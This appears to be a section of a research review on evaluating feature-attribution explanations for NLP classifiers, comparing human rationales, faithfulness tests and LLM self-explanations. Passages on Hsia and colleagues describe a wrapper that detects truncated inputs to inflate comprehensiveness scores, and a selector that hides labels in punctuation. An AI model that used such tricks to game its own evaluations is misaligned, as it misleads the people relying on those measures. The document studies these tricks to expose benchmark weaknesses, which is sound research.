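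Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested models that predict the next word. For example, the verb after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" should be plural because its subject is *companies*. An explanation passes their test if the highest-scoring noun that fits the prediction outscores the highest-scoring noun that doesn't, here *U.S.* or *Europe*. Two of their datasets test number, and the other two test the gender of pronouns. The best method on the Transformer was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 30 copies of the input with random noise added. Its pass rates were between .84 and .99, compared with .73 to .85 for Integrated Gradients and .55 to .78 for the method without noise.

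| | Atanasova and colleagues | Attanasio and colleagues | Ding and Koehn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | inference; sentiment of reviews and tweets | misogyny in tweets | number and gender agreement |
| Model | BERT, CNN, LSTM | BERT | Transformer and two recurrent language models |
| Combining scores | L2 norm or mean within each embedding | sub-word tokens left separate | signed Gradient×Input within each embedding |
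| Human reference | highlights | the researchers' own expectations | nouns that fit the prediction |
| *k* or measure | mean average precision, no *k* | inspection of examples, no *k* | pass rate, no *k* |
| Winner | Gradient×Input with L2 norm, on BERT | SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion | SmoothGrad, on the Transformer |

### What could explain the reversals

The treatment of negative scores is the best-tested explanation. Atanasova and colleagues found that, for BERT, Gradient×Input matched human rationales better than LIME and Shapley value sampling on all three tasks when they used the L2 norm, but worse than both on all three when they used the mean. Zaman and Belinkov found the same reversal when they retested BERT on e-SNLI. The method of reducing each embedding's scores to one number can therefore determine whether gradient-based methods rank above or below perturbation-based ones.

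Removing the sign doesn't always help. When Ding and Koehn replaced the signed scores with a norm, SmoothGrad's average pass rate on the Transformer fell from .92 to .55. Their test requires nouns that point to the wrong verb form to have low scores, preferably negative ones, but a norm gives high scores to strong evidence against the prediction as well as strong evidence for it.

Some of the apparent conflict arises because papers use the same name for different methods. Kamp and colleagues note that their results favor Vanilla Gradient, whereas Ding and Koehn prefer Integrated Gradients to "vanilla gradient". But Ding and Koehn multiply the gradient by the embedding, which most papers call Gradient×Input. Zaman and Belinkov's results are consistent with both findings, since signed Integrated Gradients beat signed Gradient×Input, and the plain gradient without signs beat both.

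Kamp and colleagues tested another possible cause, the choice of *k*. With a fixed *k*, LIME, Partition SHAP and Vanilla Gradient generally agreed best with people and with other methods, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers selected peaks in the scores instead. The choice of *k* cannot explain why Atanasova and colleagues disagree with Attanasio and colleagues, because neither group selected a top *k*.

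A more likely reason for that disagreement is the human reference, which neither study varied. Attanasio and colleagues had no annotators and judged the explanations of a few examples themselves. They also asked a different question. One of their classifiers wrongly labeled the harmless sentence "Ann is in the kitchen" as misogynous, and they counted an explanation as plausible if it pointed to the stereotype behind the mistake. Nobody would highlight *Ann* as evidence of misogyny. These are the scores:

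| Method | Ann | is | in | the | kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | .25 | .16 | .08 | .10 | .21 |
| Integrated Gradients | −.15 | .18 | .12 | −.33 | −.22 |
| SHAP | .27 | −.31 | −.15 | −.01 | .27 |
| Sampling-and-Occlusion | .28 | −.19 | −.06 | .10 | .07 |

If the expected words are *Ann* and *kitchen*, scoring the top two words gives plain gradients and SHAP a token F1 of 1, Sampling-and-Occlusion .5 and Integrated Gradients 0. An overlap measure would therefore not reproduce the preference for Sampling-and-Occlusion over plain gradients, at least on this sentence. Attanasio and colleagues disliked the gradients because they were all positive and so could not show which words counted against the label. This complaint is reasonable, but top-*k* selection does not take it into account.

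The ranking of methods also varies by task. *Learning to Explain* applied the same kind of model, max-pooling and rule for choosing *k* to several datasets. On SST-2, LIME had a token F1 of .347 and Integrated Gradients .287. On HateXplain, Integrated Gradients scored .345, LIME .290 and SHAP .276. Hate speech as a subject is therefore unlikely to explain why the misogyny study favored SHAP. A direct test would compare the misogyny classifiers' explanations with annotators' highlights. None of these studies tested whether the sub-word pooling rule changes the ranking.

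### Training a network to predict highlights

*Learning to Explain*, from January 2026, trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would highlight. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from the last layer of a BERT classifier. Each of the layer's 12 attention heads supplies two weights, one from BERT's special classification token to the token being scored and one in the other direction. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these weights into a probability that the token is important. ExpNet has 417 parameters, and BERT stays unchanged.

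ExpNet learned from two datasets at a time and explained texts from the third. These are its token F1 scores:

| | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | .398 | .468 | .473 |
| Best existing method | .350 | .356 | .396 |
| Random selection | .258 | .293 | .387 |

The last row corrects the probable swap in the paper's random scores. Among existing methods, Grad-CAM did best on CoLA and HateXplain, and two methods that combine attention with gradients or relevance scores tied for best on SST-2.

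ExpNet's lead is less impressive after allowing for the number of words selected. On SST-2, its precision was .285 and its recall .660, so it selected 2.3 times as many words as the reference contained. The best existing methods selected slightly fewer than the reference contained. If kappa is calculated from these figures, the existing methods score higher if the reference covers more than about 13 per cent of the words, which it almost certainly does. On HateXplain, where people marked roughly 39 per cent of the words, kappa would be about .13 for ExpNet and .14 for Grad-CAM. ExpNet keeps a clear lead only on CoLA, where the fixed *k* made the existing methods select nearly every word.

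ExpNet had the highest ROC AUC, a measure of ranking, on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods scored slightly higher than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain. On SST-2, the main problem may be the cut-off of .5, which selects too many words. The choice of attention weights could also be better. On HateXplain, a version that used only attention toward the classification token had an F1 of .503, compared with .473 for the full network.

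HateXplain has human highlights, but a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote ExpNet's training rationales for SST-2 and CoLA, about 8,400 in total. The researchers chose the model and refined the prompts using small sets of human examples, and kept only texts where the model's label was correct. On SST-2, the model's highlights matched the human ones imperfectly, with an F1 of .69.

The paper is less clear about who wrote the test rationales. According to the main text, two people independently annotated the test sets for SST-2 and CoLA. According to the appendix, the language model wrote the rationales and two people verified only a subset, covering 195 of the 436 test texts for SST-2 and 51 of the 161 for CoLA. If the appendix is right, more than half of the rationales in each test set were not checked by a person. The reported agreement between the two people, an alpha of .84 on SST-2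 and .64 on CoLA, may also be too high, because people who correct the same draft tend to leave the same words in place.

HateXplain provides the best test of whether ExpNet matches people, because its test rationales come from people and ExpNet had learned only from the language model's rationales for the other two tasks. The test is not entirely independent, though, because the researchers chose the language model partly for its agreement with HateXplain's annotators.

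### Evidence from other languages

Evidence from other languages is harder to interpret. The main Italian example in the misogyny study is one invented sentence, tested with and without the first word of a vulgar interjection. Removing that word raised the predicted probability of misogyny from .03 to .97. SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion had both given the word a strongly negative score, as the researchers expected. However, one sentence can't establish a ranking for Italian.

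In *Disagreeing Rationales*, the classifier trained on majority-vote highlights matched people better in Portuguese than in English. But the Portuguese annotators also agreed more with each other, so the higher score may reflect that agreement rather than a better explanation.

Zaman and Belinkov transferred automatic highlights from English to 14 other languages. Mean average precision on these highlights ranges from .54 in Chinese to .93 in Thai. These figures measure how consistently one attribution method treats translations of the same text, not how well it agrees with Chinese or Thai speakers.

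## Whether overlap with people shows that an explanation is faithful

The overlap between attribution scores and human rationales depends on whether the classifier relies on the same words as people and whether the attribution method identifies the words the classifier relies on. Researchers usually don't know either, and a single overlap score can't establish both, so a method that selects the words people highlighted may still give an unfaithful explanation.

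### Two unknowns and one score

Suppose two classifiers label the film review positive. One relies on the three gold words, *cinematography*, *unforgettable* and *warm*. The other relies on *The*, *plot* and *and*, because of an accident in its training data. A faithful method reports whichever words the classifier used. Two unfaithful methods ignore the classifier. One picks the first three words of the review, and the other picks the longest three.

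| Classifier relies on | Method | Selected words | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gold words | faithful | cinematography, unforgettable, warm | 1.00 |
| the gold words | picks the first words | The, plot, drags | 0 |
| The, plot, and | faithful | The, plot, and | 0 |
| The, plot, and | picks the longest words | cinematography, unforgettable, drags | .67 |

An F1 of 0 can mean that the method failed, or that it worked perfectly on a classifier that relies on words people wouldn't highlight. The gendered words in the explanations of biographies may be a real example of such reliance. High overlap is ambiguous too, because people tend to highlight long and unusual words, and so do some methods that don't depend on the classifier.

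A small calculation shows how much depends on what the researcher already knows. Let $h$ be the probability that the classifier relies on the words people use. Suppose a faithful method gives high overlap 90 per cent of the time if it does and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't, while an unfaithful method gives high overlap half of the time in either case. If the method was equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful before the comparison, then

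$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{high overlap}) = \frac{.9h + .1(1-h)}{.9h + .1(1-h) + .5}$$

This probability is .50 when $h = .5$, so the comparison provides no evidence about faithfulness. It rises to .64 when $h = 1$. It falls to .17 when $h = 0$, because a faithful method would have highlighted the odd evidence the classifier used.

Resck and colleagues make a similar point with two imaginary explanations of a positive film review, only one of which highlights sensible words. Both may be faithful, because they explain two different classifiers. Their own method tries to increase plausibility by changing what the classifier relies on. It adds a term to the training loss that compares the human rationale $R$ with random selections of words from the same text:

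$$-\ln\frac{e^{z(R)}}{\sum_j e^{z(R_j)}}$$

Here $z$ is the logit of the correct class, and the selections $R_j$ include $R$ itself. The term is small when the human rationale gives the correct class a much higher logit than the random selections do. The formula leaves out the attribution scores because Resck and colleagues didn't want to train the classifier to manipulate its explanations. Training a classifier's attention to match the highlights, and then using that attention as the explanation, carries more of that risk. But even with their method, a rise in overlap shows a change in the classifier's evidence only if the attribution method is faithful. They say they assume this, and that no perfectly faithful method is apparent.

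### The argument against human judgment

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment. If people understood the classifier well enough to judge whether an explanation described it correctly, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can provide a correct explanation to use as the reference. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to tests that rely on gold labels, because an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a reference based on the right label reflects what the classifier should have done.

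They extend the objection to tests of whether explanations help people. A system could highlight random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached its predictions. The highlights would also overlap somewhat with human rationales whenever the system was right, since people mark content words.

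This argument is convincing when nobody knows what the classifier uses, but it doesn't rule out comparisons where researchers have established this in some other way. If a classifier demonstrably relies on *unforgettable*, an attribution method that gives the word a low score is wrong, and a human highlight on the word is a correct reference. In the calculation above, overlap likewise becomes informative as $h$ approaches 0 or 1. The hard part is establishing what the classifier uses without an attribution method.

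### Planting the evidence

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, solved this problem by supplying the evidence themselves, inserting artificial words into some of the training texts and making those words determine the label. In the simplest version, one inserted word indicated one class and another indicated the other. In harder versions, a word counted only if a second one was also present, or the order of two words determined the label.

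They then checked that the classifier had learned the shortcut. If it had, it should be almost always right on new texts where the inserted words determine the label, while a classifier trained on the original texts should do no better than guessing. After this check, the inserted words are known to matter, so precision among the top *k* words does test faithfulness. The right *k* is also known, because it is the number of inserted words.

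If a model labeled a film review positive because it contained the invented word *zim*, a faithful method should rank *zim* first. A method that ranked *unforgettable* first would be wrong, even though its ranking would look more plausible to people.

Some popular versions of attribution methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, and the results varied with the type of classifier and shortcut. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test for each new task and model. A method that fails this test is hard to defend. But a planted word may be easier to detect than natural evidence, which often consists of several weak clues, so a method that passes may still fail on ordinary reviews. The verb tests of Arras and colleagues use more natural evidence, but they assume that a model that gets the verb right has used the subject.

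### Removing the rationale or keeping only the rationale

Perturbation tests don't require anyone to know the evidence in advance. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the rationale. The two measures from ERASER are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

Here $x \setminus R$ is the text without the rationale. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

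Suppose the token scores for the film review are exactly additive and the classifier gives an empty text a .29 probability of being positive. The scores add up to .61, so the full review has a probability of .90. These are the results for the max-pooled top three words and for the gold rationale:

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
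| unforgettable, warm, but | .30 | .89 | .60 | .01 |
| unforgettable, warm, cinematography | .25 | .94 | .65 | −.04 |

The gold rationale is better on both measures because *cinematography* contributes .17 in total, while *but* contributes only .12. The gold rationale's sufficiency is negative because the shortened text no longer contains *drags*.

Real classifiers are seldom additive. These tests rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Redundant words violate this assumption. If *warm* and *unforgettable* were each enough for the classifier's prediction, a faithful explanation that named only *warm* would have low comprehensiveness.

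Like LIME and SHAP, these tests use unnatural texts. Without its top three words, the film review reads "The plot drags the cinematography is and". If the probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence, or the classifier may behave erratically on broken sentences. Comparing the fall with the effect of removing random words helps, but removing different words can damage a sentence in different ways.

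Researchers have tried to solve this problem by changing how the classifier is trained. One method removes the highest-scoring words from all the texts and trains a new classifier on what remains. Another adds randomly masked texts to the original training data so that the classifier is familiar with them. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues object in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that a retrained classifier is no longer the one that needed explaining. Training on masked texts from the start avoids this objection, but it doesn't help explain a classifier already in use.

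### Agreement and faithfulness in ERASER

If overlap were a good substitute for faithfulness, the methods that agree best with people should also do best when words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues tested this by applying attention weights, gradients and LIME to the same classifiers. These are their results for movie reviews and for CoS-E, the multiple-choice questions that require common sense:

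| Method | Movies: AUPRC | Compr. | Suff. | CoS-E: AUPRC | Compr. | Suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .417 | .129 | .097 | .606 | .080 | .217 |
| Gradient | .385 | .142 | .112 | .585 | .124 | .226 |
| LIME | .280 | .187 | .093 | .544 | .223 | .143 |
| Random scores | .259 | .058 | .330 | .594 | .072 | .224 |

AUPRC measures agreement with people, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averaged over several rationale lengths. On the movie reviews, the ranking of attention, gradients and LIME by agreement is the reverse of their ranking by comprehensiveness. Attention agrees with people much better than LIME does, but removing the words LIME selects lowers the classifier's confidence more. Attention and LIME have almost the same sufficiency scores.

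On CoS-E, random scores match human rationales about as well as attention does, and better than gradients or LIME. Yet LIME's comprehensiveness is about three times that of random scores. Someone who judged LIME by its overlap with human rationales would have rejected the method that best found the words affecting the output. The classifier answered only 49 per cent of these questions correctly, so it may often have relied on words that a person would ignore.

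A method can score best on both agreement and comprehensiveness, as LIME did on e-SNLI, with an AUPRC of .513 and a comprehensiveness of .437. Across the seven datasets, however, attention had the highest agreement on five and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because both measure the effect of deleting words. If the classifier behaves oddly on sentences with missing words, LIME may be finding the words whose removal most disrupts the classifier's predictions.

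DeYoung and colleagues also tested systems in which one network selects words and another classifies the text using only those words. They regard such explanations as faithful by construction. On the movie reviews, one such system, trained without human rationales, classified with an F1 of .92, but the token F1 between its selections and the human highlights was only .32. If the selected words are its evidence, the system classified well using mostly different evidence from people's.

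The selecting network reads the whole text, though, so it could predict the label itself and encode it in the words or punctuation it selects. Hsia and colleagues describe a network that selects a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. The second network could then classify perfectly, but the "rationale" would explain nothing. EVAL-X, a set of measures, uses a separately trained classifier to detect such codes, but Hsia and colleagues show that simple codes can still get optimal scores on it. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that researchers should test claims of built-in interpretability like any others.

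### Better scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues also showed that a classifier can get excellent comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores with no improvement in its explanations. Their method exploits the fact that shortened texts are easy to recognize. They trained a second BERT model to tell whether an input was an original text, an explanation on its own, or a text without its explanation. It also had to infer which label the explanation was for. A wrapper around the classifier then did one of three things:

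1. For an original text, it returned the classifier's usual output.
2. For an explanation on its own, it set the probability of the explained label to 1.
3. For a text without its explanation, it set that probability to 0.

On original texts, the predictions and explanations therefore stayed the same, and so did the F1 of 92.4 per cent on movie reviews. These are the comprehensiveness scores, with the top tenth of the tokens as the explanation:

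| Explanation | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .18 | .89 |
| Integrated Gradients | .26 | .83 |
| LIME | .38 | .82 |
| Random words | .01 | .65 |

With the wrapper, random words scored higher than any real attribution method did without it. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness by an average of 0.63.

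Sufficiency on the movie reviews improved by only .05, because there was less room. The original classifier already gave the predicted label an average probability of 86 per cent when it saw only the explanation. There is also a limit to how good the two scores can be together. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness removes the full text from the calculation:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} - \text{sufficiency} = p(R) - p(x \setminus R) \le 1$$

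The difference depends only on the two shortened texts, which are the inputs the wrapper controls. With LIME on BoolQ, the wrapper reached the maximum of 1.

The experiment doesn't show that published scores are wrong, because nobody would install such a wrapper to explain a classifier honestly. The danger is greater when researchers train classifiers to improve these scores. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* describes earlier work that included sufficiency in the training loss. A classifier trained this way could learn to treat shortened texts differently without anyone intending it. Comparing several attribution methods on one fixed classifier is safer, because the classifier has not been adapted to the test.

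The original classifier still gave the predicted label an average probability of 78 per cent after the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens was removed. Long reviews repeat their verdict, so even a faithful explanation may have low comprehensiveness if it is short.

### Human rationales under the same tests

Human rationales can also fail faithfulness tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested them as if an attribution method had produced them, using six datasets and four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. If human rationales score badly on faithfulness, an explanation could match them perfectly and still score badly.

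Some of the failures were the annotators' fault. One claim was that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotator highlighted the sentence with the release date but not the earlier sentence with the album's title, so the rationale was insufficient. In another example, a Wikipedia comment contained two insults, and the annotator highlighted only one. The highlighted insult was enough for the classifier to recognize a personal attack, but removing it barely changed the classifier's output because the other insult remained.

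In other examples, the problem was with the classifier or the measure. An annotator sensibly highlighted *sits* and *laying* as the contradiction between two sentences, but the classifier lost nearly all its confidence when given only those words. It apparently hadn't learned to recognize the contradiction without the rest of the text. For a harmless Wikipedia comment, the human rationale was empty, and it seemed almost perfectly sufficient because the classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty text.

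To correct for such default predictions, Carton and colleagues divide by the change in probability when the whole text disappears. If $N$ is that change, $s$ is sufficiency and $c$ is comprehensiveness, with negative values counted as 0, their measures amount to

$$\text{normalized sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{s}{N}, \qquad \text{normalized comprehensiveness} = \frac{c}{N}$$

Both measures stay between 0 and 1, and higher is better. In the film review, $N$ is .61, so the max-pooled rationale scores .98 on both. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments were hardly more informative than an empty text.

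Human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets, although RoBERTa was the most accurate. Even for a single classifier, the scores kept changing during training after accuracy had stabilized. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* also found large differences between newer models. When given only the human rationale, BERT was on average less confident of the correct label, while ModernBERT was more confident. A sufficiency score therefore depends on the classifier as well as the rationale.

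A classifier can become less confident without becoming less accurate. Carton and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy rose on MultiRC, a reading test whose rationales are whole sentences, when it saw only the human rationales, although the rationales' average sufficiency was .85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On e-SNLI, where sufficiency was .77, accuracy fell considerably. It improved significantly when they retrained RoBERTa on rationales alone, so at least part of the fall came from the unfamiliar format rather than from missing evidence.

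To find out why rationales pass or fail, Carton and colleagues removed words from them at random, a few at a time, and watched how quickly the two scores worsened:

| Sufficiency worsens | Comprehensiveness worsens | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| slowly | slowly | many of the words are irrelevant |
| slowly | quickly | the words are redundant |
| quickly | slowly | the words work only in combination |
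| quickly | quickly | the rationale is short and every word counts |

Rationales for movie reviews, shorter sentiment texts and personal attacks were mostly redundant. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the rationale words depended on each other, which makes sense because those tasks compare two pieces of text. Redundancy is a particular problem for overlap. If a review contains five good reasons for its label, a classifier may use two of them and an annotator may mark two others. A faithful explanation would then have an F1 of 0, even though a person would accept both rationales.

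*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports that classifiers tended to do better on texts with high sufficiency values. This seems surprising because if a low value means that the rationale is informative, texts with low values should be easier to classify. For a BERT model trained to attend to the highlights in arguments, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest values than on the tenth with the lowest. The paper concludes that sufficiency reflects how the context interferes with the rationale more than how informative the rationale is.

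This pattern probably arises partly because the calculation used the probability of the correct label. If the classifier gives that label a probability of .10 for the full text, the probability can fall by at most .10 but rise by up to .90, whereas one that starts at .95 can rise by only .05. Texts that the classifier gets wrong will therefore tend to have low values whatever the annotators highlighted. Using the predicted label, as ERASER does, avoids this particular problem.

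### Language models that highlight their own evidence

A language model can also list the words behind its answer, without any attribution method. This self-explanation may overlap well with human highlights because the model has learned which words people consider evidence, whether or not it used those words to reach its answer. Two studies reach different conclusions about how faithful these explanations are.

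In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all far behind current models. They used e-SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and the medical biographies of Eberle and colleagues, and asked each model to name the same number of words as people had highlighted. For the three open models, they also computed attention weights, gradients and Gradient×Input.

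Faithfulness was tested by masking the selected words and counting how often the model changed its prediction. The table gives token F1 against human highlights and the share of changed predictions, in per cent. The attribution figures are for the best method in each case.

| Task and model | F1: named / attribution | Changed: named / attribution | Changed: random words | Changed: human highlights |
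|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before fine-tuning | | | | |
| Mistral-7B | 44.1 / 40.8 | 19.3 / 30.3 | 5.5 | 44.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.8 / 37.8 | 20.6 / 37.4 | 15.9 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.0 / 45.6 | 36.9 / 28.8 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| e-SNLI, after fine-tuning | | | | |
| Mistral-7B | 35.3 / 49.7 | 16.3 / 50.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 44.3 / 46.6 | 33.0 / 46.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.0 / 49.2 | 22.3 / 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |

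On the biographies, the words that Mistral and Llama-2 named agreed better with people than the attribution scores did, but masking them changed fewer predictions. Judging these explanations by overlap would therefore have favored the less faithful kind. For Llama-3, the named words agreed better with people, and masking them also changed more predictions.

On e-SNLI after fine-tuning, attribution was better on both measures for all three models. Masking the words that Mistral and Llama-3 named changed fewer predictions than masking random words. This may be partly because the models didn't always follow instructions. Fayyaz and colleagues note that a model may name the wrong number of words, or words that aren't in the text, which leaves less to mask.

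The paper concludes that attribution is more faithful than self-explanation, and after fine-tuning the best attribution method outperformed self-explanation in all nine combinations of model and task. Some of the differences are tiny, however. For Llama-2 on the biographies, the figures were 16.8 and 14.2 per cent, a difference of about three texts. The comparison also favours attribution because it uses the best of three attribution methods but only one way of asking the model to explain itself.

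*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* cites the study as evidence that attribution also agrees better with people. This is true for e-SNLI and FEVER after fine-tuning, but on the biographies the named words still agreed better for two of the three models. The FEVER scores are weak evidence about agreement, because random words had an F1 of 33.9 per cent there and the best attribution score from any open model was 40.4.

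Fine-tuning mattered because the open models were initially very bad at two of the tasks. On e-SNLI, their accuracy was between 31 and 38 per cent, about what random guessing among three labels would give. Mistral and Llama-2 gave the same answer even when every word was masked, so no explanation could have passed the test. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that such fixed answers explain some of the inconsistent results in earlier studies of self-explanations.

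Llama-3's results on FEVER before fine-tuning show the problem of unnatural inputs. Masking random words changed 12.7 per cent of its predictions, but masking the entire text changed only 1.3 per cent. Removing more evidence should not have less effect, so many of the changes must have come from the gaps in the text rather than the loss of particular words.

As the last column of the table shows, masking the human highlights changed more predictions than masking either kind of explanation in five of the six rows, and tied with attribution in the other. The models evidently depended on the words people chose, so when an attribution method missed those words, the method was probably at least partly at fault. Overlap can be evidence about faithfulness when, as here, a separate test has shown that the human words matter to the model.

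Brandl and Eberle reach a more favorable conclusion about self-explanations. They compared four open-weight models' self-explanations with LRP scores on sentiment classification, the detection of forced labor in news articles, and claims about climate change. Agreement with people varied greatly with text length and task difficulty. They tested faithfulness on texts the models had classified correctly and found that the words the models named did support their predictions. Much of the LRP score went to structural and formatting tokens instead.

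The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Fayyaz and colleagues included misclassified texts and based their main conclusion on fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning changes how a model classifies, but it doesn't teach the model to describe that change. On e-SNLI, it lowered the F1 of the words named by all three models and raised the F1 of the gradient-based methods. Restricting the test to correct answers also favors self-explanations. If a model is right for the usual reasons, listing those reasons is likely to be faithful, whether or not the model can detect how it works.

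The attribution methods also differ, and the high scores LRP gives formatting tokens aren't necessarily a mistake. A model that answers a prompt may depend on the line breaks and labels that show where the review ends and the question begins. People wouldn't highlight those tokens, so a faithful explanation would then score badly on overlap. A researcher who only wants to know which words of the review mattered could exclude the formatting tokens from the ranking.

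*Mind the Gap* (2025), a broader comparison of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, supports some caution. It found that self-explanations largely correlate with human judgment, but that the reasoning people perceive in them differs from the model's actual reasoning. The study included counterfactual self-explanations, in which the model changes the text so that its answer should change. These are easier to check than a list of words, because a researcher can give the changed text back to the model and see whether the answer changes.

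### Legal experts as judges

Overlap can also be low for trivial reasons, such as an annotator's habit of marking whole phrases. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, avoided this by asking a legal expert to judge the extracted passages directly. Their classifier, a version of LEGAL-BERT for long documents, was trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation.

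The expert evaluation covered ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. One expert read the facts of each case, knowing that the court had found a violation, and extracted the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert then read three sets of passages per case, one from the first expert and one from each of two automatic methods, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one. Passages could therefore pass even if the first expert had chosen different words.

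The automatic methods scored well for faithfulness on Carton and colleagues' normalized measures, but the rationales they extracted from the model differed substantially from the experts'. If the faithfulness scores are right, LEGAL-BERT predicts violations from evidence that a lawyer would not accept. That would be important to know before relying on its predictions, and a method trained to imitate lawyers' highlights might have hidden it.

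The faithfulness scores are weaker evidence than they seem because both methods choose passages using criteria close to those that later score them. MaRC searches for a short selection that preserves the prediction on its own and changes it when removed. The other method, adapted from Chrysostomou and Aletras, tries passages of several lengths, chosen by several attribution methods and even by random scores, and keeps those whose removal changes the output most. A search like this can find passages whose removal changes the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the case, such as an awkward break in the text.

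The expert judgments also have limits, because one person judged all 30 sets of passages. However, the categories came from guidelines that four legal experts had developed over twelve pilot decisions, discussing in detail what it means for a passage to support a conclusion. The second expert also judged the first expert's passages by the same standard as the automatic ones, which makes it possible to tell a general reluctance to accept short extracts from a problem with the passages the automatic methods chose.
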